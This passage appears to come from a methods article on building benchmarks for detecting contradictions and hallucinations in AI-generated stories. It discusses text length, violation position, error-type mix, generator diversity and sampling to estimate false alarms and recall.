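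The main set can still be brought closer to natural errors without losing its balance, most easily by changing length. On TRIVIA+, the fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.73 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.50 for those over 5,000, while the judge's fell from 0.71 to 0.62. Some of these drops may reflect a different share of hallucinations among the long items, but detectors also did worse on long stories in FlawedFictions.

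Text length and the distance between a constraint and its violation are separate properties, because a long story can state a constraint just before breaking it. A benchmark builder can put the same constraint and violation into texts of 500, 2,000 and 8,000 words and vary the distance between them at each length. The violation also shouldn't always come last. Li and colleagues report that errors in generated stories tend to appear around the middle, whereas every ContraTales contradiction is in the final sentence. The faithful versions need the same lengths and positions, or detectors could use the differences as cues.

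The mix of error types affects a detector's overall score even if its performance on each type stays the same. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories, about 54% of the errors that Li and colleagues' judge found concerned details such as appearance, names and quantities, and 31% concerned the timeline or plot logic. Only 4% concerned characterisation, which includes what characters know and can do. All four printed ContraTales constraints concern something a character lacks, can't do or must avoid.

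Suppose a detector catches 90% of contradictions about details and 50% of those about time. It would catch 86% overall on a benchmark with nine detail contradictions for every time contradiction, but only 75% if the two types appeared in the proportions found in Claude's stories. Reporting each type separately lets users apply their own weights. This is better than copying one model's mix of errors, because the mix varies. In GPT-4o's stories, errors of timeline and plot were more common than errors of detail.

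Several generators should each write both errors and faithful versions. HalluPeer used several generators for the errors but did not have the same ones write the faithful versions. A benchmark paper should report results for each generator, because an average would hide a detector's dependence on one of them.

The builder can keep the main set balanced, which makes the best use of a limited number of items, if they also add a large random sample of ordinary outputs to measure false alarms. Both sets need to use the same prompts. In HALLMARK, rewording the prompt changed a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 points, although it hardly changed the ranking of models.

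### Collecting natural contradictions to hold out

The held-out set of natural contradictions costs the most to build. At GPT-5's rate in ConStory-Bench, collecting 173 contradictions would take about 1,900 stories and 17 million words, compared with about 460 stories and 660,000 words at MiniMax-M1's rate. Weaker models are therefore much cheaper to use, but their contradictions may be more obvious than those made by the models people use.

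If annotators read only the outputs that detectors flag, they have even less to read, but the benchmark leaves out contradictions that every detector misses, as it does with a model filter on injected items. This makes every detector's recall look too high. The builder can limit this problem by having people also read a random sample of the outputs that no detector flagged. If they read 300 of 10,000 such outputs and find no contradictions, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%, so the detectors could still have missed about 100 contradictions. If the detectors had found 173, their combined recall could be as low as 63%.
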